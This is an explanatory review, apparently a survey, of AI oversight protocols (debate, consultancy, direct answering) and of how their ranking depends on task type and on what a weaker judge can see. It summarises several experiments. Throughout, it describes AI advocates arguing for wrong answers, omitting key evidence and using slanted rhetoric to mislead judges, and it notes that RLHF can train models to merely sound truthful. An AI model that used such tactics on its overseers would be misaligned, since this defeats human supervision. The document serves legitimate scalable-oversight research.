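# How the ranking of AI oversight protocols changes with the task and with what the judge can see

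## Debate, consultancy and direct answering

Oversight protocols are procedures by which a weaker judge, either a person or a less capable language model, decides whether a stronger AI system is right. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other and the judge gives a verdict. In consultancy, a single AI system argues and the judge may question it. Researchers compare both with direct answering, in which the judge gets no AI help. No protocol ranks first on every task. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested the protocols on nine tasks with large language models (LLMs) in every role. Debate generally beat direct answering when the debaters could read a source text that the judge could not, but results were mixed when the judge and debaters saw the same material.

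### Why a weaker judge has to supervise

Much of the training that turns a language model into a usable assistant relies on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and the first model is trained to produce outputs with high predicted scores. The method depends on raters who can tell a good output from a bad one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when raters can't, RLHF trains models to sound truthful whether or not they are. Raters soon reach that limit when they have to check a long program or a report on an unfamiliar branch of chemistry.

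Replacing the rater with a model does not remove the difficulty. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, think it natural that developers will use the previous generation of model to judge the next one during training, in which case the judge is weaker than the trained model from the start. The general problem is called scalable oversight. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe it as supplying labels, rewards or critiques that stay reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance.

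*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two agents receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human then decides who won, and each agent tries only to win. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one agent says Alaska while the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge did not have to think of passports beforehand, only to follow the one line of argument that the agents chose to dispute. Irving and colleagues developed the idea by analogy with complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. In their account, debate's usefulness depends on lying in such a game being harder than refuting a lie. They treat this as an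 empirical matter, so it may hold for one kind of question and fail for another.

The claim is hard to test because people most need this kind of help on questions whose answers nobody can check. Bowman and colleagues address this with an experimental design called sandwiching. The experimenters pick a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group tries to get reliable answers with the model's help, and the experts only mark the results at the end. The debate experiments use a cheaper version in which an existing answer key replaces the experts, so the experimenters know the right answer but the judge does not. In the 2026 work, Kenton and colleagues used the answers to their mathematics problems only for measurement, not for debate training, because a developer who had such answers would train on them directly and need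 no judge.

### One question under each protocol

Suppose a 5,000-word story follows Ines, who runs a river ferry and sinks it one night. The question is why she sinks it. Option A is that she wants the insurance money, and option B is that she wants to keep a column of soldiers from crossing. B is correct, but an early scene in which Ines worries about her debts makes A tempting.

Under direct answering, the judge picks between two options after seeing the question but not the story. Its accuracy is therefore usually close to chance. Experimenters like fiction because general knowledge is almost no help with it, which is why Michael and colleagues used science-fiction stories. Direct answering can also reveal whether the story was in a judge model's training data, because the model may then score well above half without help. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran this baseline in *Debating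 with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* partly to check for this.

In full-text answering, the judge reads the whole story, including the parts about the debts and the soldiers, and decides, again without AI help. This serves as an upper reference for reading tasks, since a judge who hears about the story only through advocates is unlikely to do much better than one who has read all of it.

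In assigned consultancy, the experimenters give one AI system, the consultant, an answer to defend. The consultant has read the story. If its answer is A, it writes an argument based on the debts and doesn't mention the soldiers. The judge asks a question, perhaps whether anyone else had a reason to want the ferry gone, and the consultant replies. After a fixed number of rounds, three in the experiments of Khan and colleagues, the judge chooses between A and B. The consultant may quote the story, and a software tool checks that the quoted words occur in it, so a consultant can mislead by selecting evidence but cannot pass off an invented quotation as a verified one. The experimenters either choose the consultant's side at random or run every question twice, once for each side, so the consultant argues for the wrong answer half of the time.

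That last feature is deliberate but disputed. Michael and colleagues, who introduced consultancy, meant it as a worst-case version of RLHF, with a single adviser whom the judge has no grounds to trust. They add that a model trained by RLHF may well be right more than half the time. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, object that forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would not endorse can make the baseline artificially weak. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with the baseline in their 2024 comparison.

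In open consultancy, the consultant reads the story and argues for the answer it would itself give, instead of an assigned one. A consultant that reads the story well argues for B, but one that misreads it argues for A just as fluently, so the judge still cannot take the advice on trust. However, the share of wrong advice now equals the consultant's own error rate instead of one half. To measure open consultancy, Kenton and colleagues reused those of their assigned consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one the consultant model chose when it answered the question directly.

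Debate adds a second AI system with access to the same story. One debater is assigned answer A and the other B. Each writes an opening argument without seeing the other's, then reads the transcript so far and writes again, usually for three rounds. The debater for A quotes the scene about the debts. The debater for B quotes a passage in which Ines counts lanterns on the far bank, and adds that the story never mentions an insurance policy. The judge reads the transcript and chooses an answer. Khan and colleagues limited transcripts to 900 words in both debate and consultancy so that length would not decide the comparison. A consultant had 300 words per speech and each debater had 150. In some experiments the debaters take turns within a round, or the judge may ask them questions. The requirement that debaters defend opposing answers was added later, since the two agents in the 2018 game may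 give the same answer.

In open debate, one debater, the protagonist, argues for the answer it would itself choose, and the other must argue against it. If the protagonist picks B, the correct answer, the opponent has to make what case it can for A from the debts. If the protagonist wrongly picks A, the opponent argues for B, and the judge still hears about the soldiers.

The proposer-critic form needs no list of options. The proposer writes its own answer ("she sinks it to stop the soldiers"), the critic assesses it, and the judge rules on whether it is correct. In the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, the critic may agree or disagree, and both the proposer and the critic can win. In the 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues give the critic whatever reward the proposer fails to earn, and in one prompt they instruct it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. In some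 runs the proposer then gets a rebuttal. When the critic must always object, the judge can learn only from the quality of its objections, not from whether it agrees.

In each form of debate covered here, a judge who stands outside the argument gives the verdict. In "multiagent debate", by contrast, several models read one another's answers, revise their own, and settle on an answer by convergence or majority vote. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposed this method, and *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) later examined it.

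### Judge accuracy

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge's final verdict is correct. For direct answering and debate this is a plain count. For consultancy it depends on how often the consultant is on the right side. Write *a* for the judge's accuracy when the consultant argues for the correct answer, and *b* for the judge's accuracy when it argues for the wrong one. Assigned consultancy then scores

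(*a* + *b*) / 2,

which is the average that Khan and colleagues use. If an open consultant picks the correct answer on a share *p* of the questions, open consultancy scores

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

In a hypothetical example, a judge accepts correct advice 90% of the time and rejects wrong advice 40% of the time. Assigned consultancy, where the consultant argues for the correct answer on half the questions, then scores 65%. If the consultant instead chooses which answer to argue for and is right on 80% of questions, and the judge responds in the same way, open consultancy scores 80%. A debate score of 75% would beat assigned consultancy and lose to open consultancy, even though the judge is equally discerning in both forms of consultancy. A judge who always believes the consultant would score 50% in assigned consultancy and match the consultant's accuracy in open consultancy. A high score for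 open consultancy can therefore mean that the judge checks well, or only that the consultant is usually right.

The same problem arises in the proposer-critic form, where the verdict is "correct" or "incorrect". If the proposer solves 80% of the problems, a judge who approves every answer is 80% accurate. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1, a score computed separately for correct and incorrect answers and then averaged, so that a judge cannot do well by always giving the same verdict.

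### What the judge cannot see and what the judge cannot do

An AI system can have two kinds of advantage over its judge. Information asymmetry is a difference in what each can see, as when the debaters have read a story and the judge has not. Giving the judge the story closes this gap. A capability gap is a difference in knowledge or reasoning that remains when both see the same material. For example, a judge and a debater may both see a geometry problem that only the debater can solve. A debater that learned more biochemistry in training than the judge knows also has a capability advantage, since its knowledge doesn't come from a document withheld from the judge.

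Experimenters began with information asymmetry because it is easy to produce. The announcement of the original proposal, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), describes a game in which debaters see a whole image and the judge sees only a few pixels. It explains that the game substitutes "debaters have knowledge the judge lacks" for debaters with capabilities the judge lacks. Reading tasks make the same substitution by giving debaters a text that the judge can't read. Khan and colleagues, whose judges lacked the text but were otherwise meant to be as capable as the debaters, note that future models may surpass their supervisors in respects other than what they can read. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, avoid this substitution by pairing a strong debater model with lay people or with models that score lower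 on standard benchmarks. However, a benchmark lead is a poor measure of the gap on the particular question under debate.

Kenton and colleagues compared three types of task in 2024. In a hidden-passage task, such as the question about Ines, the debaters or the consultant have a source text and the judge sees only what they quote from it. In a closed question, such as a medical or law exam question, a school mathematics problem or a small logic puzzle, nobody has a source text. In a question with an image, the judge and the debaters see the same picture, such as a diagram or a chart. Closed questions and questions with images are both shared-input tasks, because the judge sees everything the AI systems see. The comparison uses GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, both as closed questions and as a hidden-passage task in which the debaters, but not the judge, also get an expert's written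 explanation of the answer.

The baseline that debate has to beat depends on the type of task. On a hidden-passage task, a judge who answers directly does little better than guessing, while a judge who can read the full text is far more accurate. Debate can therefore improve accuracy a lot just by passing evidence from the text to the judge. On a shared-input task, direct answering and full-text answering are the same, because the judge already has all the material. Debate can then help only by improving how the judge reasons about that material, and a persuasive argument for the wrong option can also talk the judge out of a correct answer.

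### When a ranking reverses

A ranking reversal occurs when changing the task or what the judge can see changes which of two protocols gives the higher judge accuracy. If *D* is the accuracy under the first protocol minus the accuracy under the second, the ranking reverses between two conditions when *D* is positive in one and negative in the other.

Suppose that debate scores 75% and direct answering 50% on a hidden-passage task, so *D* is 25 points. If both score 80% on a shared-input task, debate's advantage has disappeared but the ranking has not reversed, and a developer who used debate would lose only what it spent on running the debates. If debate instead scores 78% and direct answering 84%, *D* is −6 points and the ranking has reversed, so the judge would do better without the debaters. Debate's accuracy still rose from 75% to 78%, but direct answering's rose more. An experiment that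 fails to detect a difference on the second task does not establish a reversal, since the true value of *D* could be on either side of zero.

Most reversals occur between debate and direct answering, the comparison that shows whether the judge should take AI help at all. Comparing debate with assigned consultancy tests what an opponent adds when the lone adviser is wrong half of the time. Debate usually wins, helped by the consultant's forced errors. Debate can win or lose against open consultancy, depending on how often the consultant picks the right answer. In the invented example above, the judge was right 90% of the time after correct advice and 40% after wrong advice, so a debate accuracy of 75% wins if the consultant picks the right answer on fewer than 70% of the questions and loses if it does so on more.

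## Reading tasks with the passage hidden from the judge

Debate's best results come from experiments on one reading test, where the debaters can read a story and the judge cannot. In two earlier experiments on the same test, human judges could look at the story, and arguments for opposing answers did not help them.

### The QuALITY test and verified quotes

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) is a multiple-choice test on English texts of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words, most of them science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg. Hired writers read each text in full and wrote questions with four options. Five people then tried each question with only 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more seconds to answer, while other people answered with no time limit. About half of the 6,737 questions went into the HARD subset because most of the timed readers got them wrong. Three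 new readers with unlimited time answered a sample of these hard questions, and their majority vote was right on 89.1% of them.

The unhurried readers also marked which wrong option was the most tempting. Debate experimenters can therefore cut the four options to two, the correct answer and a wrong one that a debater can plausibly defend. The readers also rated how much of the text each question required. Michael and colleagues used those ratings to drop questions that needed only a sentence or two of context, because a debater could settle them with one quotation.

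A judge who cannot see the story needs protection against invented evidence. In the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the interface highlighted certified quotes in yellow and listed them in the order they appear in the story. Khan and colleagues automated the check for debates between language models. The debater puts each quotation between tags, and a program searches the story for an exact match, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. The program then marks the quotation as verified or unverified, and the judge is told to trust only verified quotations.

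The tool cannot stop a debater from ending a quotation just before a sentence that reverses its meaning, but the opponent can supply the missing sentence. Khan and colleagues consider the tool essential to their result because without it, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story in which that answer is right.

### Two null results with the passage in view

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for a correct or an incorrect answer to QuALITY questions. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three extracts from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong, because a wrong answer is harder to defend. The two writers on a question worked independently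 and did not reply to each other.

The judges were 194 crowd workers. They could study the question and the two options for as long as they liked before starting a timer that gave them 90 seconds with the whole passage. During that time they could read any part of it, and clicking on an extract scrolled the passage to where the extract appeared. When the time ran out, the passage disappeared and the judge had 30 seconds to answer.

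Parrish and colleagues compared three conditions: the passage alone, the passage with extracts, and the passage with both extracts and arguments. For about half of the questions, the wrong option had tempted both the hurried and the unhurried readers in the original test. On those questions, accuracy was 68.0% with the passage alone, 73.3% with extracts, and 71.7% with extracts and arguments. The arguments gave no improvement beyond that from the extracts. Accuracy was much the same in pilot trials with limits of 60 and 120 seconds, so the time limit does not seem to explain the result. Nearly a quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them.

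One possible explanation was that the arguments did not respond to each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore paid writers to rebut the existing arguments (*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, 2022). They tried out 32 judges and kept the better half. In the trial, the judges gave verdicts on the arguments before they could open the passage. In the main experiment, they could read the passage from the start and had up to five minutes for each of two judgments, one after the opening arguments and one after the rebuttals.

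By the second judgment, the judges were right on 74.8% of questions when they had the passage and extracts, and on 72.2% when they also had the arguments and rebuttals. They abstained on 7% to 8% of questions in both conditions. Under a payment scheme that rewarded abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure, they were right on 66.7% and 64.7%, and abstained far more often. None of these differences with and without the arguments was statistically significant.

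The titles of the two papers suggest a broader failure than the experiments measured. Both papers compared the arguments with a baseline in which readers had the passage and extracts. Opposing writers with money at stake had picked those extracts, so the baseline already contained part of what a debate supplies. A paragraph of advocacy did little for readers who had the best quotations from both sides and could look up the rest, but the experiments do not show how the same readers would have done without the passage.

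### Human debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues, most of them from the same New York University group, hid the passage from the judge. Their 19 debaters and judges included 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, of which at most 250 could be quotation. A consultant had twice those limits, so the judge received the same amount of text per round in both protocols. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, so quotations from one round could reveal up to 1.8% of an average story.

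The judge could ask questions, stated a probability for each answer after every round and decided when to stop. The score was

log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. The logarithm makes honest probabilities the best policy, and the small charge for each round keeps the judge from prolonging the debate until most of the story is on the table.

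The experiment had no direct-answering condition, but the judges' opening probabilities are nearly as good a baseline. These were between 45% and 55% in 91% of the debates, so the judges were guessing before anyone spoke. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people (154 debates) and 74% of the time after assigned consultancies with people (96 consultancies). Michael and colleagues report this difference as significant at *p* = 0.04. They estimated from the debaters' doubts about the answer key that no judge could expect to score much above 92.5%. The debates were also shorter than the consultancies, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0.

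The comparison is weaker because Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but added consultancy only in June, and the group of participants changed in between. They ran partial checks for the effect of this change, but did not randomly assign people to the two protocols over the whole period.

Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Human judges were right in 78% of GPT-4 debates and 80% of GPT-4 consultancies, too close to tell which protocol was better. GPT-4 was a poor debater on this task. It quoted less than half as much per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters.

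GPT-4 was also bad at arguing for wrong answers. When a human consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges accepted it 40% of the time. When GPT-4 did so, judges chose the right answer 87% of the time, compared with 74% when GPT-4 argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's dishonest arguments were clumsy enough for judges to recognize, while judges remained somewhat suspicious of its honest ones. Consultancy caught up with debate partly because GPT-4 was bad at misleading judges, which is the danger of consultancy, so we can infer little from this result about a more persuasive model.

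### The comparison by Khan and colleagues

Khan and colleagues tested that more persuasive model a few months later. They used five language models as debaters and consultants, but only GPT-4-Turbo for both roles in the main comparison. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts of each speech, and another model that had not seen the story picked the most persuasive one. Debates and consultancies both ran for three rounds, with transcripts limited to 900 words. Four models served as judges, and GPT-4-Turbo was the strongest. Each judge read every transcript twice, with the order of the answers swapped, because model judges tend to favour the answer in one position.

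For the human experiment, Khan and colleagues recruited 30 judges and kept 21 after a training and test phase. The selection was based on how well the judges agreed with one another and the quality of their written explanations, not on their accuracy. The 21 judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. In some sessions they read a finished transcript, and in others they could question the debaters or the consultant during the exchange.

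| | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 48% | 60% |
| Assigned consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Full-text answering | 92.5% | 89% (taken from QuALITY) |

For the model judge, debate closes about 60% of the gap between direct answering and full-text answering, while assigned consultancy closes about an eighth. Debate also outperformed consultancy for every judge model when Khan and colleagues moved to a set of 400 questions. It did better with human judges too, whether they read finished transcripts (*p* = 0.001) or took part (*p* = 0.048). Debate had also outperformed consultancy in every earlier pilot experiment that included both, although the prompts, word limits and debater model changed between pilots.

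Two of the human figures are not directly comparable with the 88% for debate. The 60% for direct answering comes from a later session with 24 questions, and these differ from the questions in the debates because Khan and colleagues never showed a judge the same question twice. The gap of 28 points is too large for that to matter much. The 89% is more of a problem, because Pang and colleagues measured it on the whole HARD subset, while Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly. Readers with the full text would probably have done better than 89% on those questions, so the near tie between 88% and 89% does not show that a person who watches a debate does as well as one who reads the story.

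The human judges could also tell fairly well when they were right. In debates without live questions, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. A developer could accept those verdicts and send the rest for closer study.

The table has no row for open consultancy, which limits what one can conclude from debate's win. An open consultant that understood the stories as well as the full-text judge would be right on about 92% of the questions. A judge who always believed it would also score about 92%, well above the 76% for debate.

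### Debate as evidence retrieval

Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of all 161 cases that their human judges got wrong. In 74% of the consultancies among them, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant who was arguing for the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues found the same fault in 52% of the consultancies that their judges got wrong. Debate removes that fault, because the consultant's opponent has a reason to produce the evidence. But in 67% of the debates that Khan and colleagues' judges got wrong, the debater with the correct answer had chosen its quotations poorly, and often the story held a passage that would have settled the question.

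In the dispute about Ines and her ferry, a single consultant can leave out the soldiers no matter what the judge asks. In a debate, each side gains by finding the passage that the other would rather omit, so the judge gets both passages.

In another experiment, Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as both expert and judge in debates and consultancies where the experts could use only quotations, only arguments in their own words, or both. In both protocols, accuracy was highest with quotations alone and lowest with arguments alone. The arguments helped the side with the wrong answer more than they helped the judge. Khan and colleagues kept both quotations and arguments in their main experiment because people find quotations without commentary hard to follow and because the combination is closer to how people use language models. The results match those of Parrish and colleagues two years earlier,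 whose hurried human readers gained from the extracts but not from the arguments.

If debate works mainly by showing the judge relevant passages, more rounds should add little once the judge has seen the best ones. With a GPT-4-Turbo judge, accuracy was no higher after six rounds than after one or two, and with weaker judges it fell. Letting human judges question the debaters did not make the judges more accurate either. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also reports that judges were equally accurate in one-turn and two-turn debates, although debaters cannot rebut each other in a one-turn debate.

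Yet the amount of text that reaches the judge cannot fully explain the results. In the human experiment of Michael and colleagues, judges did better with debate than with consultancy, even though debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average and consultants revealed 5.8%. Michael and colleagues explain that an opponent makes claims more trustworthy even when no quotation supports them. When a consultant presents no evidence against their own account, the judge cannot tell whether the story contains none or the consultant has hidden it. In a debate, an opponent who has read the same story can win by contradicting a false account, so the lack of a good reply is evidence that the account is true. This inference depends on the opponent's skill, and it would have failed in the many debates where the debater with the right answer overlooked the best passage.

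### Detective stories and slanted rhetoric

Later studies have also hidden the passage from the judge, but mostly to study other questions. For example, *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) used the same QuALITY setup to evolve better debating prompts. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well human judges resist rhetoric when they cannot read the story.

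Liu and colleagues took four detective stories with known solutions. One model argued that the real culprit was guilty, and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers had most often blamed. Each side laid out favourable facts, then argued, then rebutted. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments in one of four slanted styles: padding, needless jargon, logical fallacies, or heavy reliance on whatever the judge had heard first. Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the slant moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. None of the four styles had a significant effect on its own.

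The design probably makes the judges look more vulnerable than they would be in a live debate. When Liu and colleagues rewrote one side, they left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never answered the slanted argument or pointed out its fallacy. They also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six model judges. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of unanswered rhetoric selected for having swayed a judge, which is closer to the one-turn setting of Parrish and colleagues than to a full debate.

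The judges' accuracy is more troubling for debate. They were right 63% of the time when the real culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when that accuser spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to speaking order, but the order was fixed within each story. The real culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so a difference in difficulty between the two pairs could produce the same gap. The two figures average about 52%, which is close to guessing and far below the 88% in the QuALITY debates. The experiment did not test consultancy or direct answering, so it cannot show how debate compares with them on these stories.

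Several things could explain the lower accuracy. The debates had no tool that marked verified quotations, although the models had instructions to keep to the facts of the story. The judges were also new to the task and had only one practice round each, whereas Khan and colleagues had trained and screened theirs. And a detective story hides its solution, so a judge may have every relevant fact and still need to work out from them who the culprit is. Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, against 46% for the others. This is only a correlation among judges who chose to explain themselves, but it agrees with the finding from the QuALITY experiments that judges do best when a concrete fact from the text settles the question.

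### What a hidden passage can stand in for

Khan and colleagues hid the text for practical reasons. A judge with the same material as the debaters can ignore the transcript and answer from its own knowledge, and their trials without a hidden text showed little benefit from debate. Hiding the text also lets experimenters use the most capable model available as the judge, which mattered in 2024 because weaker models weighed arguments badly. A long story also helps the debater who has the wrong answer. Models trained to be honest often concede when they have to defend a false answer to a mathematics or general-knowledge question, and the judge then learns the right answer without debate being tested. A 5,000-word story nearly always contains something that supports the tempting wrong option, so the debater keeps arguing.

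Michael and colleagues add that the source is much too long to fit into the debate, as the sources for many real questions about science or history would be.

Even a strong judge is much less accurate without the source. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports an experiment without debate in which three models of different strength judged whether source documents supported each of 1,100 claims. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on supported and on unsupported claims, was 0.57 to 0.59 without the documents and 0.78 to 0.80 with them, where guessing gives 0.5. A frontier model without the documents did worse than a mid-range model with them.

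The main objection to this design is that supplying a missing text is a different task from helping a judge who reasons less well than the debaters. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, call information asymmetry "a poor proxy for capability asymmetry". They argue that a sophisticated lie can mislead even a knowledgeable judge if following it takes more reasoning than the judge can manage. Carro and colleagues cite a similar 2024 objection that verified quotes and privileged access to the text limit how far QuALITY can test the advantages theory predicts for debate.

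Khan and colleagues' results support the objection. Their model judge scored 92.5% when given the story, so it could already do the task and lacked only the text. Debate recovered part of the accuracy it would have had with the text. The experiment shows that two opposed advisers can recover hidden facts for a judge who is able to use them, and do so much better than one adviser who is wrong half the time. It cannot show that debate helps a judge do better than it could alone with all the information. If two debaters dispute a step in a proof, both can quote the step accurately, and a judge who cannot follow it learns nothing from the quotation.

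The errors in the QuALITY debates point to this limit. In 26% of the mistaken debates in the 2024 study, the correct answer was hard to show with quotations, and in 14% it required large inferences or guesses beyond the text.

Hiding the passage resembles one real situation, in which a supervisor could understand a large body of material but has no time to read it, such as a manager who must approve a change to a million lines of code. But the manager can usually open the file at the line a debater cites and read the surrounding code. The judges in the study by Parrish and colleagues could do the same with their stories, and once they had the extracts, the arguments did not make them more accurate.

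## Tasks where judge and debaters see the same material

Kenton and colleagues (2024) used the same debater model and protocols whether or not a text was hidden from the judge. Debate beat direct answering for three of the four judges when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but for only one judge on closed questions, where no text was hidden.

### Nine tasks and four judges

The study used 128 two-option questions from each of nine tasks and required about five million calls to language models. In three tasks, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not: the story in QuALITY, the Wikipedia article in BoolQ (a set of yes-or-no questions), and an expert's explanation in one version of GPQA. In the five closed tasks, the judge and debaters saw the same material. These tasks were GPQA without the explanation, exam questions from many school and college subjects (MMLU),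 questions that invite popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA), school mathematics, and logic puzzles. The ninth task, MMMU, consists of college-level questions with images.

For most of the multiple-choice datasets, Kenton and colleagues kept the correct answer and one wrong answer picked at random. A random wrong answer is usually less tempting than the ones Khan and colleagues chose for their QuALITY debates, so a judge can more often reject it without help, and a debater has less to argue in its favor.

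Gemini Pro 1.5 played all debaters and consultants in the main comparison. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5. Gemma 7B was the weakest, and GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 were about equally good. Only Pro 1.5 could read images, so it was the only judge on MMMU. Debates lasted three rounds, and the two debaters wrote at the same time. For each speech, the debater wrote four drafts and Pro 1.5 picked the most persuasive. The judges answered without first writing out any reasoning.

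The word limit favoured debate over consultancy. Kenton and colleagues limited every speech to 150 words, so a judge could read up to 900 words of argument in a debate but only 450 in a consultancy. Khan and colleagues had given both protocols the same total. The extra length probably mattered little, because accuracy did not change significantly when Kenton and colleagues cut both protocols from three rounds to one.

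### Results by task and judge

The table shows how debate compared with direct answering.

| Judge | Hidden-passage tasks | Closed questions | Questions with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Debate worse | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (*p* = 0.037) | Not tested |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Debate better | No clear difference (*p* = 0.1) | Not tested |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Debate better | Debate worse | No clear difference (*p* = 0.11) |

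On the hidden-passage tasks, every judge did best when it could read the full text. Even Gemma 7B, which gained nothing from debates about the text, benefited from reading it. Debate was therefore still a substitute for reading, as it was for the judges in Khan and colleagues' QuALITY experiments.

The only clear ranking reversal was for Pro 1.5, which did better with debate when the text was hidden and better alone on closed questions. GPT-3.5 did better with debate under both conditions. Gemma 7B never benefited from debate, and the result for Pro 1.0 on closed questions is too uncertain to count as a loss or a gain. Pro 1.5 was the same model as its debaters, which would not be the case for a developer who wants to supervise a stronger model.

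Pro 1.5 was also hard to improve on. Answering alone, it picked the correct option on 84% of the closed questions, so debate could correct at most 16% of its answers and risked making it change some of the other 84%, which were already right. On the image questions Pro 1.5 scored 71% alone, which left more room for improvement, but debate still made no clear difference.

Debate beat assigned consultancy on both hidden-passage tasks and closed questions. Before this study, the only evidence for this came from QuALITY. The report is inconsistent on image questions. According to the main text, consultancy did significantly worse than the other protocols, but in an appendix the image task is an exception to the low *p*-values for the gap between debate and consultancy. On closed questions with Pro 1.5 as judge, the judge did best answering directly, with no advocate, followed by debate and then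 consultancy.

### GPQA with and without an explanation

GPQA gives the sharpest contrast between the two conditions because both use the same kind of question. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions to be hard to answer even with a search engine. They also wrote the explanations that debaters can quote in the hidden-passage version.

Debate gave little or no benefit on the group of tasks that includes the closed version, but it beat direct answering on the group that includes the hidden-passage version. Kenton and colleagues tested the differences between protocols for each group rather than each dataset, so the evidence for this contrast is weaker for GPQA than for the groups.

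The GPQA explanation changes more than what the judge can see. It gives the debaters knowledge they may have lacked, because a model that cannot solve an organic chemistry problem can still quote the sentence that contains the solution. It also favours the debater with the right answer. The explanation is written to show why that answer is right, so the opponent has little to quote, whereas a QuALITY story contains passages that seem to support the wrong answer. The judge also gains a way to check claims, since the closed version has no tool for verifying quotations. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation makes GPQA much simpler.

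Direct answering, however, is the same test in both versions of GPQA, because the judge sees only a science question and two options. In a story task, showing the judge the story about Ines and her ferry raises the judge's unaided accuracy, so debate has a higher score to beat. Taking the explanation away from the GPQA debaters leaves the judge's unaided accuracy unchanged, but the debaters know less. Debate can therefore lose its advantage either because the judge needs less help or because the debaters can give less.

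Neither version of GPQA tests debaters who have read the explanation but may not quote it or mention that it exists. That experiment would be cleaner, because the debaters would know much more than the judge, as a more capable model would, and the judge would have no certified text to rely on.

### Earlier trials without a hidden text

Before settling on QuALITY, Khan and colleagues tried debate without a hidden text. They used GPT-4 as both debater and judge on ten benchmarks, including MMLU, and debate did better than a single model on only one of them, TruthfulQA. The baseline for each benchmark was the best score a single model reached with any of four prompting methods: the bare question, five worked examples, an instruction to reason step by step, or an instruction to plan first. Taking the best of four scores slightly overstates single-model performance, but a developer who could use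 any of those methods would also choose the best, and each takes less compute than a debate.

GPT-4 scored above 70% on each of these benchmarks from the question alone. Khan and colleagues thought that debate might do better where the judge had more room to improve, so they tried GPQA, on which GPT-4 scored below 40% with four answer options. Debate did not help there either. They report this trial only as an anecdote, but they say it failed because the debaters lacked the scientific knowledge to build a persuasive case. That explanation fits the comparison between the two versions of GPQA.

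Khan and colleagues also tried a weaker judge, Claude 2, with GPT-4 as the debaters. On tasks such as MMLU, Claude 2 did no better after reading the arguments than alone. The researchers suspected that it was too poor at weighing arguments, and recommended repeating the experiment with the next generation of models.

The debaters tended to concede false answers, which should have made debate look better than it was. Debate still failed to beat the single model on nine of the ten benchmarks, so the trials probably do not understate its value for those models.

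### Changes to the procedure

Kenton and colleagues varied the debate procedure on all three types of task and found that few of the details mattered. This makes it less likely that a poor result for debate comes from running it badly.

Going from three rounds to one made no significant difference, which matches the QuALITY results and is odd if debate works by exposing errors. Letting the debaters take turns, so that the second could answer the first within the round, also had no significant effect. Accuracy did not fall much when each debater wrote a single draft instead of choosing the best of four. Khan and colleagues had found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate on QuALITY, but they used up to 32 drafts and had a model in the judge's role choose among them. Kenton and colleagues had the debater model choose, and the chosen speeches were more persuasive but did not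 make the judge much more accurate.

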